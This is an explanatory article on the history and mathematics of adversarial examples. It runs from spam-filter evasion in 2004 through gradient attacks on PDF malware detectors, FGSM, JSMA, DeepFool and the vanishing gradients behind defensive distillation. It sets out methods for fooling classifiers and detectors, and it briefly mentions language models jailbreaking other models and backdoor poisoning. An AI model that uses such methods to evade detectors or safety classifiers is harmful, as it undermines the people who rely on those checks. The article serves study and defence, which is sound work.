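# Small input changes that fool image classifiers, and why writing on offensive AI cites them

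## Classifiers, perturbations, and AI as target or instrument

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a picture one of a fixed set of labels, such as "pig", "airliner" or "bus". An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. With images, the alteration, or perturbation, is usually too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Robustness*, a set of tutorial slides by Mądry and Kolter, gives what has become a standard example. A classifier labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding a pattern of noise multiplied by 0.005 leaves the pig looking the same to a person, but the classifier now labels the photograph "airliner" with 99% confidence.

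Researchers had studied ways to evade spam filters since 2004, and in 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that small input changes could fool neural networks that classify images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then presented attacks that succeeded on every image tested and broke the leading defence of the time. Writers on offensive AI, which is the use of AI to carry out attacks, now cite this paper, although AI is the target of the attacks it describes.

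### From pixels to a label

A greyscale picture h pixels high and w pixels wide is a list of h × w brightness values, which Carlini and Wagner scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour picture has three times as many values, because each pixel has one each for red, green and blue. A 28 by 28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit therefore has 784 values, and a 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why papers often give the size of a perturbation as a fraction like 8/255.

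A classifier is a function from such a list, x, to a label. In a neural network the computation runs through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds some constants, and applies a simple non-linear rule (the usual one replaces negative numbers with zero). The last layer produces one raw score for each label. These scores are the logits, z. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

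probability of label i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ))

Suppose the labels are "pig", "airliner" and "bus", and their logits are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier picks the largest, so the label is "pig".

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so (12, 11, 10) gives the same three probabilities as before. With wider gaps, such as (20, 10, 0), the label stays the same but its probability rises to 0.99995. The 99% on the airliner therefore reflects a wide gap between logits and doesn't guarantee that the label is right.

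### Training changes the weights, an attack changes the image

A loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is for a picture, given its correct label. Classifiers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct label. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a pig and 2.41 if it shows a bus.

Training is the search for weights that make the loss small on a large collection of labelled pictures. The training program computes the gradient, a list of numbers that measure how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times.

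An attacker can use the same machinery on the other argument of the function. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two problems side by side, with θ for the weights, y for the correct label and δ for the perturbation:

- training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y)
- attack: keep θ fixed and choose δ, from a set of permitted perturbations, to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y)

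The gradient that the attacker needs has one entry for each pixel value instead of one for each weight. If the gradient for three pixels is (3, −1, 0), brightening the first by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03, darkening the second by 0.01 adds about 0.01 more, and changing the third slightly currently makes no difference. Each contribution is tiny, but a photograph has some 150,000 pixel values, and the attacker can change them all in the directions that raise the loss. The gradient is only accurate close to the current picture, so the stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute it after each one. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, such as "airliner", computes the loss as if that label were correct and changes the pixels to lower it.

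This is also why the noise on the pig follows a computed direction. Perturbations along such a direction easily change the label, whereas random noise seldom does, as Mądry and colleagues point out.

### How big is a perturbation?

Research on adversarial images mostly uses three measures of how small a perturbation is. As an example, a picture of three grey pixels could be changed by the perturbation δ = (0.1, 0, −0.2).

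- The L0 distance is the number of pixels changed. Here it is 2.
- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of 0.1² + 0.2², or about 0.22.
- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one value, here 0.2.

Under an L0 limit, an attacker can change only a few pixels but may change them drastically. An L∞ limit, usually written ε, allows changes to every pixel as long as no value moves by more than ε.

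None of the three distances matches what people notice. A faint haze that shifts all 150,528 values of a photograph by 8/255 has an L2 distance of about 12, and so does a patch of roughly seven by seven pixels changed from pure black to pure white. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance is a perfect measure of human perception, and they leave finding a better one to others. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) uses handwritten digits to show how poorly distance can rank images by similarity. One "3" and one "7" in the standard collection differ in only 63 pixels, while uniform noise over a digit changes far more pixels and leaves it readable. By both L0 and L2, a digit can be closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself.

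L∞ handles that case better but fails on others. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that rotating a picture very slightly produces a large distance by any of these measures, even though hardly anyone will see a difference. Conversely, the paper notes, a small perturbation that removes a few important edges can change what a person sees.

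Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people 50 bird photographs each, some untouched and some perturbed under L∞ limits from 1/255 to 8/255. Viewers mostly missed the perturbations at 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, but perturbations within that limit cut an ordinary network's accuracy on the same collection of birds from 73.7% to 0.15%. At 8/255, the default limit in many robustness papers, viewers spotted over 80% of the perturbations. They had seen sample perturbations beforehand, so casual viewers would presumably spot fewer.

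The other experiment held the limit constant and varied the attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which concerns models that take in both images and text, reports a test in which ten people each looked at 40 perturbed images, ten from each of four attack methods, all at ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Each person had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one method and about 30% from each of two others. Because everyone had to pick exactly half, these figures rank the methods but are not detection rates. They still show that perturbations within the same L∞ limit can look very different to people.

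Researchers still use these distances to limit attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defends the practice, though it calls attacks within such limits a poor match for real threats. The limits are exact, so two laboratories can test the same claim, and a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. But passing the test is only weak evidence that a model can withstand an attacker who ignores the limit.

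### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A claim that a model is secure is meaningful only if it specifies the attacker. Security researchers call this specification a threat model, and Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claimed defence is either impossible or trivial to refute, because an unrestricted attacker could replace the picture or tamper with the model's weights.

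An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder. In some applications, only one kind of error helps an attacker. For example, a malware writer wants a detector to label a malicious program as harmless and gains nothing if it labels a harmless program as malicious.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers, or not even those. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds a grey-box range in between, which includes attackers who know how the network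 is built but not its weights. It describes black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a test of the worst case.

Carlini and colleagues defend the white-box assumption, which can look too generous to the attacker. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the old rule from cryptography that a defence should hold up even if the enemy knows how it works, because designs leak. Carlini and Wagner add the practical reason that an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute that imitates it, attack the substitute with full knowledge, and use the resulting images against the original. This works because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transfer.

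Researchers usually require the altered picture to stay within a set distance of a starting picture that the attacker did not choose. They then measure either how often an attack succeeds within that limit or how small a perturbation is enough for each picture. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) also describes looser rules. Under one, the attacker may change the starting picture by any amount, provided its content is preserved. Under another, there is no starting picture, and the attacker may use any input that has the required content. Malware fits this last rule better than any distance limit, because the program has to keep working but does not need to resemble an earlier version.

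Attacks also differ in when they happen. An evasion attack alters the input to a finished model. A poisoning attack happens before that, during training, and corrupts the data the model learns from. For instance, an attacker might plant doctored samples so that a malware detector learns to treat a certain kind of malicious file as legitimate. In the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks need access at both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later gives the finished model an input with the same pattern. The perturbed pig is purely an evasion attack, since it leaves the training data and weights unchanged.

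### AI as target, AI as means

Attacks can be grouped by whether they target an AI system and whether they are carried out using AI. These two properties are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | AI is not the means | AI is the means |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is the target** | An ordinary optimisation program perturbs a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it. | A language model searches for prompts that get another language model to break its safety rules. |
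| **AI is not the target** | A caller talks an employee into giving up a password. | A language model writes personalised phishing emails to a company's staff. |

The upper row holds attacks on AI, whatever tools the attacker uses. The right-hand column holds offensive AI. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) divides the field in much the same way and calls the study of AI models under attack "adversarial AI". The two areas overlap, since an AI-powered attack on a model counts as both adversarial and offensive AI. An attack on a model that uses basic algorithmic or statistical techniques counts only as adversarial AI.

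A perturbed image made by ordinary optimisation belongs in the upper left cell, under "target only". The attacking program repeatedly computes a gradient and adjusts the pixels, and it learns nothing from one image to the next. A white-box attacker runs the victim's own network to obtain the gradient, but the network still counts only as the target because the attacker is using it to work out how to fool it.

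An attack changes category if the attacker trains a second network to alter the input. Schröer and colleagues cite MalGAN, a neural network that generates malware samples able to get past detectors, and they count it as both AI as target and AI as instrument. A black-box attack with a substitute model is harder to place. The attacker does train a model, but only to compute gradients, so the attack could reasonably go in either category.

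Schröer and colleagues found academic papers and news articles that do not distinguish "adversarial AI" from "offensive AI", and published definitions of the second term still conflict. Official guidance has moved towards separating the two. NIST's preliminary Cyber AI Profile, released in December 2025, lists securing the components of AI systems, thwarting AI-enabled cyberattacks and using AI for defence as distinct areas of work.

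## 2004 to 2015: Evading spam filters and the first adversarial images

Research on fooling classifiers began with email spam, because spammers were already trying to evade the filters. By 2003, many spam filters learned from messages that users had marked as spam or legitimate, counting how often each word appeared in each group. The most common kind, a naive Bayes filter, scores each word by the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. Words typical of spam score above zero, and words typical of the user's own correspondence score below it. The filter adds up the scores of the words in a new message and labels it spam if the total passes a threshold.

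A filter that adds up word scores can be fooled, because a few strongly legitimate words can cancel out the spammy ones. Graham (2003) wrote in *So Far, So Good* that spammers could get past such a filter only by using more good words or fewer bad ones. They were already trying both, but Graham's own filter still caught over 99.7% of his spam.

Another programmer, John Graham-Cumming, worked out how to find the right words. He had written the free spam filter POPFile, and he described an attack on it at a conference in early 2004. The Slashdot discussion thread *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quotes a BBC report of the procedure. Graham-Cumming sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which learned which words had helped. This produced a short list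 of words, any one of which was enough to get the message into his inbox, including "Berkshire", "Marriott", "wireless", "touch" and "comment".

This attack used one learning system against another, so AI, in its 2004 form, was both the tool and the target. Most later work, including the work on images, dropped the attacking learner and calculated the changes directly.

Slashdot readers doubted that spammers could use the method. The words worked because they were common in Graham-Cumming's own mail, so a spammer would need a separate list for each recipient. The spammer would also need to know which copies had arrived, which required hiding a tracking image in each one and relying on the recipient's mail program to load it. One reader answered that a company with a single filter for all its staff would be an easier target, since the spammer could spread the test messages over many inboxes.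 *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list post by Graham-Cumming (2004), described a simpler way to find words. He had collected the uncommon words that appeared near his email address online, and his filter treated around 40% of them as purely legitimate.

### The spammer as an opponent with a budget

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled the contest as a formal game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary incurs a penalty for each change to a message and gains something if the message gets through. The adversary's best strategy is to find the changes with the smallest combined penalty that bring the message's total score below the threshold, and to make them only if the gain exceeds that penalty.

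Suppose a message scores 2.0 above the threshold. Adding "seminar" lowers the score by 1.2 and adding "thesis" lowers it by 0.9, at a cost of 1 each. Respelling "free" lowers it by 2.1 but costs 3, because the advertisement becomes harder to read. The spammer should add the two words if delivery is worth more than their total cost of 2. With thousands of possible changes, finding the exact best combination is computationally hard. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores to whole steps, which makes the problem manageable and gives an approximate answer as precise as the user wants.

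They then computed the filter's best reply to such a spammer. In experiments on spam, the new filter did much better than the ordinary one. But Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each player knew all of the other's costs and that the spammer knew the entire filter, which they said was unlikely in practice. They also mostly studied a single move by each player, because computing a stable outcome of the full game is generally intractable.

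In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter. Their attacker has to learn enough about it to defeat it, a task they named adversarial classifier reverse engineering. They gave efficient algorithms for doing this to linear classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum of the inputs, and demonstrated them on spam data. The Lowd and Meek poster defines the attacker's cost by multiplying the size of the change to each input by a weight for that input, then adding the results. Distance measures play the same role in later work on images, but usually give every pixel the same weight.

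In 2006, Marco Barreno and colleagues extended the question from spam filters to machine learning in general in a paper titled *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, credit that paper with separating poisoning from evasion attacks and with sketching countermeasures. The taxonomy that grew out of it also classifies attacks by the damage they do. An attack on integrity gets a bad message past a filter that otherwise works, while an attack on availability makes the filter useless to its legitimate users, for example by causing it to block their ordinary mail.

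In 2005, spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where word-based filters could not read it. Filter makers responded with programs that extract text from images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise that left the text readable to people. Biggio and Roli note that the noise patterns resembled those that websites used in CAPTCHAs to keep out spammers' bots. Spammers were therefore distorting images for profit to defeat text-reading software several years before anyone distorted images to fool a deep neural network.

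### Following the gradient past a malware detector

Until 2013, research on evasion mostly dealt with classifiers that have linear or similarly simple boundaries. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) gave a method for attacking any classifier whose score has a gradient, including support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes by the widest margin they can find, and neural networks.

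Their classifier computes a score g(x), which is positive for a malicious input and negative for a harmless one. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and solves

minimise g(x), subject to distance(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The program computes the gradient of the score g, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score, and moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region if the step went outside it. It repeats this until the score stops falling. Biggio and colleagues continued past the classifier's decision boundary because a defender could catch a borderline input by adjusting the threshold slightly.

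They illustrated the method by altering a handwritten "3" so that a linear SVM labelled it "7". The total change could be as large as 5,000 grey levels, equivalent to switching about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. The altered digit looked only faintly like a 7, but the classifier reliably mislabelled it. The experiment did not aim to hide the change from human viewers.

The main test was on PDF files, which criminals often used to spread malware. Each detector counted how often about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file. Biggio and colleagues let the attacker add keywords but not remove any, since removing an embedded object can break the file. They collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of the harmless ones. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear SVM. An attacker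 who lacked the detector and trained a substitute on 100 files it had labelled did only slightly worse.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the attack stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless files, and this "mimicry" let the attack keep lowering the score. The networks had therefore looked stronger than they were, partly because the attack was weak. Later work on defences repeatedly made the same mistake of taking a stalled attack as evidence that a model was secure.

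### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached the subject from a different direction. They were investigating what deep networks learn, and presented the weakness as one of two counter-intuitive properties, with no spammer or malware writer in view. Their attack looks for the smallest perturbation δ that makes a classifier give a picture x a chosen wrong label l:

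- minimise the L2 length of δ
- subject to: the classifier labels x + δ as l, and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

The limits on the pixel values form the "box" in the attack's usual name, box-constrained L-BFGS. The condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser, because a label either changes or stays the same, and so provides no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards label l. In the form in which Carlini and Wagner restate it, the attacker minimises

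c · ‖δ‖₂² + loss(x + δ, l)

while keeping the pixel values inside the box. The constant c sets the price of distortion. If it is too high, the cheapest solution is to leave the picture almost unchanged, and the label stays correct. If it is too low, the program reaches the wrong label with a larger perturbation than it needs. The attack therefore tries a series of values and keeps the smallest perturbation that works. For each value, the L-BFGS algorithm does the minimising. It uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it choose better steps than simply going downhill. Because the loss of a neural network has many separate dips, the attack may still miss the smallest perturbation of all.

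Szegedy and colleagues tried this on small networks trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They also tried it on AlexNet, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, and on a network with about a billion weights that had learned from unlabelled YouTube images. For every picture they tested, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. On AlexNet, the typical change to a pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an image file. With changes of this size, the network labelled every picture in the demonstration "ostrich", including one of a school bus.

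They also tested adversarial examples made for one network on others. In one experiment, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one on the second. Perturbations made for one of the first two networks caused the other to misclassify 26.2% of images, and the network trained on the second half to misclassify 5.9%. Random noise of about the same size caused errors on only 2% to 3% of images.

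Those rates are modest because the perturbations were so small. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops as soon as it crosses its target's boundary, and another network's boundary is likely to lie slightly further away. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the same perturbations by a little over half, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the new size still had almost no effect. Networks trained separately on different pictures shared weaknesses, so the fault could not be just an accident of one training run.

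### Who was first?

*Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, credits Szegedy and colleagues with discovering the phenomenon and coining the term "adversarial examples". Biggio and Roli instead date the field to the spam research of 2004. They say its primary misconception is that adversarial machine learning began in 2014, when the work of Szegedy and colleagues attracted wide attention. Biggio and Roli have a stake in the matter, since both co-wrote the 2013 evasion paper, but the dates support them. Biggio and colleagues presented gradient attacks on SVMs and small neural networks at a conference in September 2013, three months before *Intriguing properties of neural networks* appeared.

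Biggio and Roli also credit the evasion paper with the first demonstration of transfer, but whether it was the first depends on what counts as transfer. The substitute in the PDF experiment was deliberately trained to imitate the target, using the target's own labels. Szegedy and colleagues showed transfer between networks that nobody had built to resemble each other, which is more surprising and more useful to an attacker. They were also the first to show that changes invisible to people could fool the large networks that then led image recognition. The security researchers have the better claim to the problem and the gradient method, while Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" and made the discovery that brought the subject fame.

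### Many small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. These pockets would be so improbable that a test set never includes one, yet so densely scattered that almost every image has one nearby, much as every real number has a rational number near it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected this explanation a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. When they moved an image steadily in an adversarial direction, the wrong label persisted over a long continuous stretch. Pockets also fail to explain transfer, because separate networks have no obvious reason to share the same ones.

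Their alternative starts from the simplest possible model, a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the inputs are x and the weights are w, the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. A perturbation δ changes it by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. Suppose no input may move by more than ε. The change is largest if every input moves by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that every term in the sum is positive. If the average size of a weight is m, the score then shifts by

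ε × m × n

The limit on each input stays the same however many inputs there are, but the shift grows in proportion to their number.

If a colour photograph has 150,528 values, every weight has size 0.01, and ε is 1/255, each input contributes only about 0.00004 to the shift, but the total is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel out. The typical shift is then proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, about 388, which gives 388 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. Both perturbations change every value by the same amount, but the one with chosen signs has almost 400 times the effect.

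To see what a shift of 5.9 means, suppose "pig" and "airliner" are the only two labels and the score is the gap between their logits. A classifier that is 99% confident of "pig" has a gap of about 4.6. Lowering it by 5.9 leaves −1.3, so the classifier is now 79% confident of "airliner". Random noise moves the gap by 0.015 and leaves the confidence at 99%. On a handwritten digit with 784 inputs, the same weights and the same ε would shift the score by only 0.03, even with the best choice of signs.

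The weight of 0.01 is an assumption, and the shift scales with it. Weights a tenth as large would give a shift of 0.59, too small to change this label. The calculation shows that a linear score can be this sensitive, but a given model's sensitivity depends on its learned weights.

### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. If the loss is nearly linear around a picture, its gradient plays the part of the weights, and the best perturbation within the limit is

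δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ loss is the gradient with respect to the pixel values, and the sign function replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. With a gradient of (3, −1, 0) and an ε of 0.01, the perturbation is (0.01, −0.01, 0). Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient and one step for each picture, whereas L-BFGS solves a long series of optimisation problems.

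Their demonstration became the best-known picture in the field. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints it with the confidence scores. GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added the perturbation, it labelled what looked like the same photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

The perturbation had an ε of 0.007, which Goodfellow and colleagues equate with the smallest step of an 8-bit image on the network's number scale. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store it. Goodfellow's team fed the altered numbers directly into the network, so the panda is evidence about the function the network computes, but it does not show that someone who can only submit an image file could fool the network.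 Redgrave and Czajka's bird photographs do show that perturbations a file can store are enough to fool an ordinary network.

The error rates on whole test sets came from larger perturbations. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, which is easy to see but leaves the digits readable. A linear softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network, a deeper model that was then among the best on this task, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. The error rate of a linear model that only had to tell 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

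The method's speed also made it practical to train networks on adversarial examples as a defence. Szegedy and colleagues had already proposed this, but L-BFGS was too slow to generate enough examples. With the fast method, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new ones throughout training, and the maxout network's error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect. However, the test used the same one-step attack as the training, so the 17.9% error rate is little evidence of how the network would handle stronger attacks. Attacks that take many small steps soon overtook the fast gradient sign method, which is now used mainly as a baseline and a teaching example. The networks in these experiments are also long obsolete.

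### What linearity leaves unexplained

Several of the results fit the linear account. Purely linear models were at least as easy to fool as deep ones, which rules out depth as the cause. Averaging the answers of twelve networks hardly helped, so the errors were not specific to individual networks. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to stored examples, still got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. But such networks generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions that were both accurate and resistant.

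The linear explanation accounts less well for transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that all networks trained on the same task come to resemble one underlying linear classifier, and therefore make the same mistakes. They tested this on digits altered to fool a maxout network. When a linear softmax classifier also got a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for an RBF network. This agreement supports a shared linear component, but the researchers accepted that it did not explain all of the mistakes or all of the transfer.

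A later paper, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), tested the assumption behind the linear explanation. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of possible pictures into regions and apply a different linear function in each. If the linear explanation were exact, a picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. The paper calculated which regions lie along the line between the two, and found that the picture and its adversarial version were in different regions. The line also crossed significantly more region boundaries than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The result does refute the strict version, but a weaker one could survive, because the one-step attack only needs the network's output to rise fairly steadily, which can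 happen across many regions if their slopes are similar.

The argument shows that a score with many small weights is easy to shift, but it does not explain why training produces such weights when people looking at the same pictures hardly respond to these changes. The weakness is also avoidable in principle. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that resists small perturbations, and that ordinary training never requires the network to learn one. Why ordinary training produces networks so far from such a function was still an open question in 2015, and later explanations look more closely at the training data.

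## 2015 to 2016: Defensive distillation and the attacks it stopped

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, so it usually changes an image more than necessary. By mid-2016, researchers had three multi-step attacks that were more precise. A team led by Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel at Pennsylvania State University devised one in November 2015. The same month, they proposed a defence that seemed to stop it almost completely.

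### Attacks that take several steps

Iterative gradient sign repeats the one-step method in smaller steps. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) moved every pixel value by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, in the direction of the gradient's sign. They then brought any value more than ε from the original back to that limit, and repeated the process with a fresh gradient, ten times for an ε of 8. The limit on each value makes this an L∞ attack. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the one-step method halved the accuracy of Google's Inception v3 network even at the smallest ε, but raising ε as far as 32 hardly lowered it further. The iterative version fooled the network more often and with finer perturbations.

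The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is designed for the L0 distance, which counts how many pixels change. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, computed how fast each label's score changes as each pixel gets brighter. For every pair of pixels, the attack adds up the two pixels' effects on the target label (α) and, separately, their effects on all other labels (β). It considers only pairs with a positive α and a negative β, picks the one with the largest −α × β, and sets both pixels to full brightness.

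The attack changes pixels in pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. Suppose one pixel has effects of 5 on the target and 0.1 on the other labels, and a second has effects of −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, but their combined effects are 4.5 on the target and −5.9 on the other labels, so the pair does. The attack stops when it has changed 112 of a digit's 784 pixels, or sooner if the classifier gives the target label. It succeeded in 97.1% of attempts on MNIST, changing 32 pixels on average. People correctly named about 90% of digits with up to 112 changed pixels, compared with 95% of unchanged digits.

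DeepFool is an untargeted attack that looks for the smallest L2 distance. At each step, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treated the classifier as if it were linear and moved the image straight to the nearest boundary between labels. With two labels, if f is the gap between their scores and g is the gradient of that gap, the step is

−f · g / ‖g‖₂²

For f = 2 and g = (3, 4), the squared length of g is 25, so the step is (−0.24, −0.32), with a length of 0.4. This step would close the gap if the classifier were linear. Since it isn't, the attack repeats the calculation from the new position, usually fewer than three times. On GoogLeNet, the resulting perturbations were about a twenty-fifth as long as those from the fast gradient sign method.

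Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also warned that an imprecise attack can give a misleading measure of robustness. They retrained a network on images made with the fast gradient sign method, then measured its robustness with both that method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method overstated the benefit of retraining and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

### Training a network on another network's answers

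Distillation originally meant training a small network to imitate a large one, so that it could run on devices such as phones. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence in which both networks have the same size and design. Their method adds a constant called the temperature, T, to the softmax function:

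probability of label i = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T))

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal. The logits (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at T = 100. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the labelled images with the softmax at a high temperature T.
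2. Run the teacher on the same images, still at T, and record its probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network of the same size on the soft labels, again at T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

A soft label for a badly written 7 might be 60% "7" and 40% "1", whereas an ordinary label would be 100% "7". Papernot and colleagues argued that ordinary labels push a network towards overconfidence and that soft labels stop it from fitting the training images too tightly. They also argued that a high temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to each pixel if the logits stay fixed. They expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity when the temperature returned to 1, but called this an intuition that needed further analysis.

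### From about 95% to under 0.5%

They tested the defence against the JSMA attack on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. From each collection they took 100 images and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, which made 900 attempts per network.

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
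|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

On MNIST at T = 100, only about four of the 900 attempts succeeded. The attack's success rate fell steadily as the temperature rose, which suggested that the temperature itself was providing the protection. The defence required only one extra round of training, left the network's design and speed unchanged, and altered accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points.

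Papernot and colleagues explained the result by pointing out that distillation had shrunk the gradients attackers rely on by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which they took to mean that the network had become smoother around each image. They concluded that the defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were already designed to be approximately optimal against any model and an attacker had no clear way to exploit knowledge of the defence. They acknowledged that L-BFGS or the fast gradient sign method might still work.

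*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then tested the defence against the fast gradient sign method. With an ε of 0.3 on MNIST, the attack succeeded 88% of the time against an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time against one distilled at T = 100. The defence had now held up against both an attack that changes a few pixels a lot and one that changes all of them a little.

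One of the original measurements was weaker evidence of robustness than it seemed. The average share of pixels that JSMA had to change on MNIST rose from 1.55% to about 14%, which Papernot and colleagues reported as a large gain in robustness. But the attack stopped after changing 112 pixels, or 14.3% of the image, so the new average probably mostly reflected that limit. The nearest adversarial example could have been much closer to the original image.

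### Gradients that round to zero

Carlini and Wagner traced most of the failed attacks to the change of temperature in the fourth step. During training, the softmax divides every logit by T, so the network learns to produce logits about T times larger to compensate. They confirmed this by adding up the absolute values of the logits for each image. The average total was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. Once the temperature returns to 1, these logits enter the softmax at full size.

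A classifier with two labels shows what happens next. If p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities, the rate at which p₁ changes with any pixel is

p₁ × p₂ × (the rate at which the gap between the logits changes)

With logits of (5, 0), the probabilities are about 0.9933 and 0.0067, and their product is about 0.0066, which is small but still usable by an attack. With logits of (500, 0), the second probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores p₂ as exactly 0 and p₁ as exactly 1. The product is then zero, and so is the gradient for every pixel, which leaves an attack that follows this gradient with no direction to move in.

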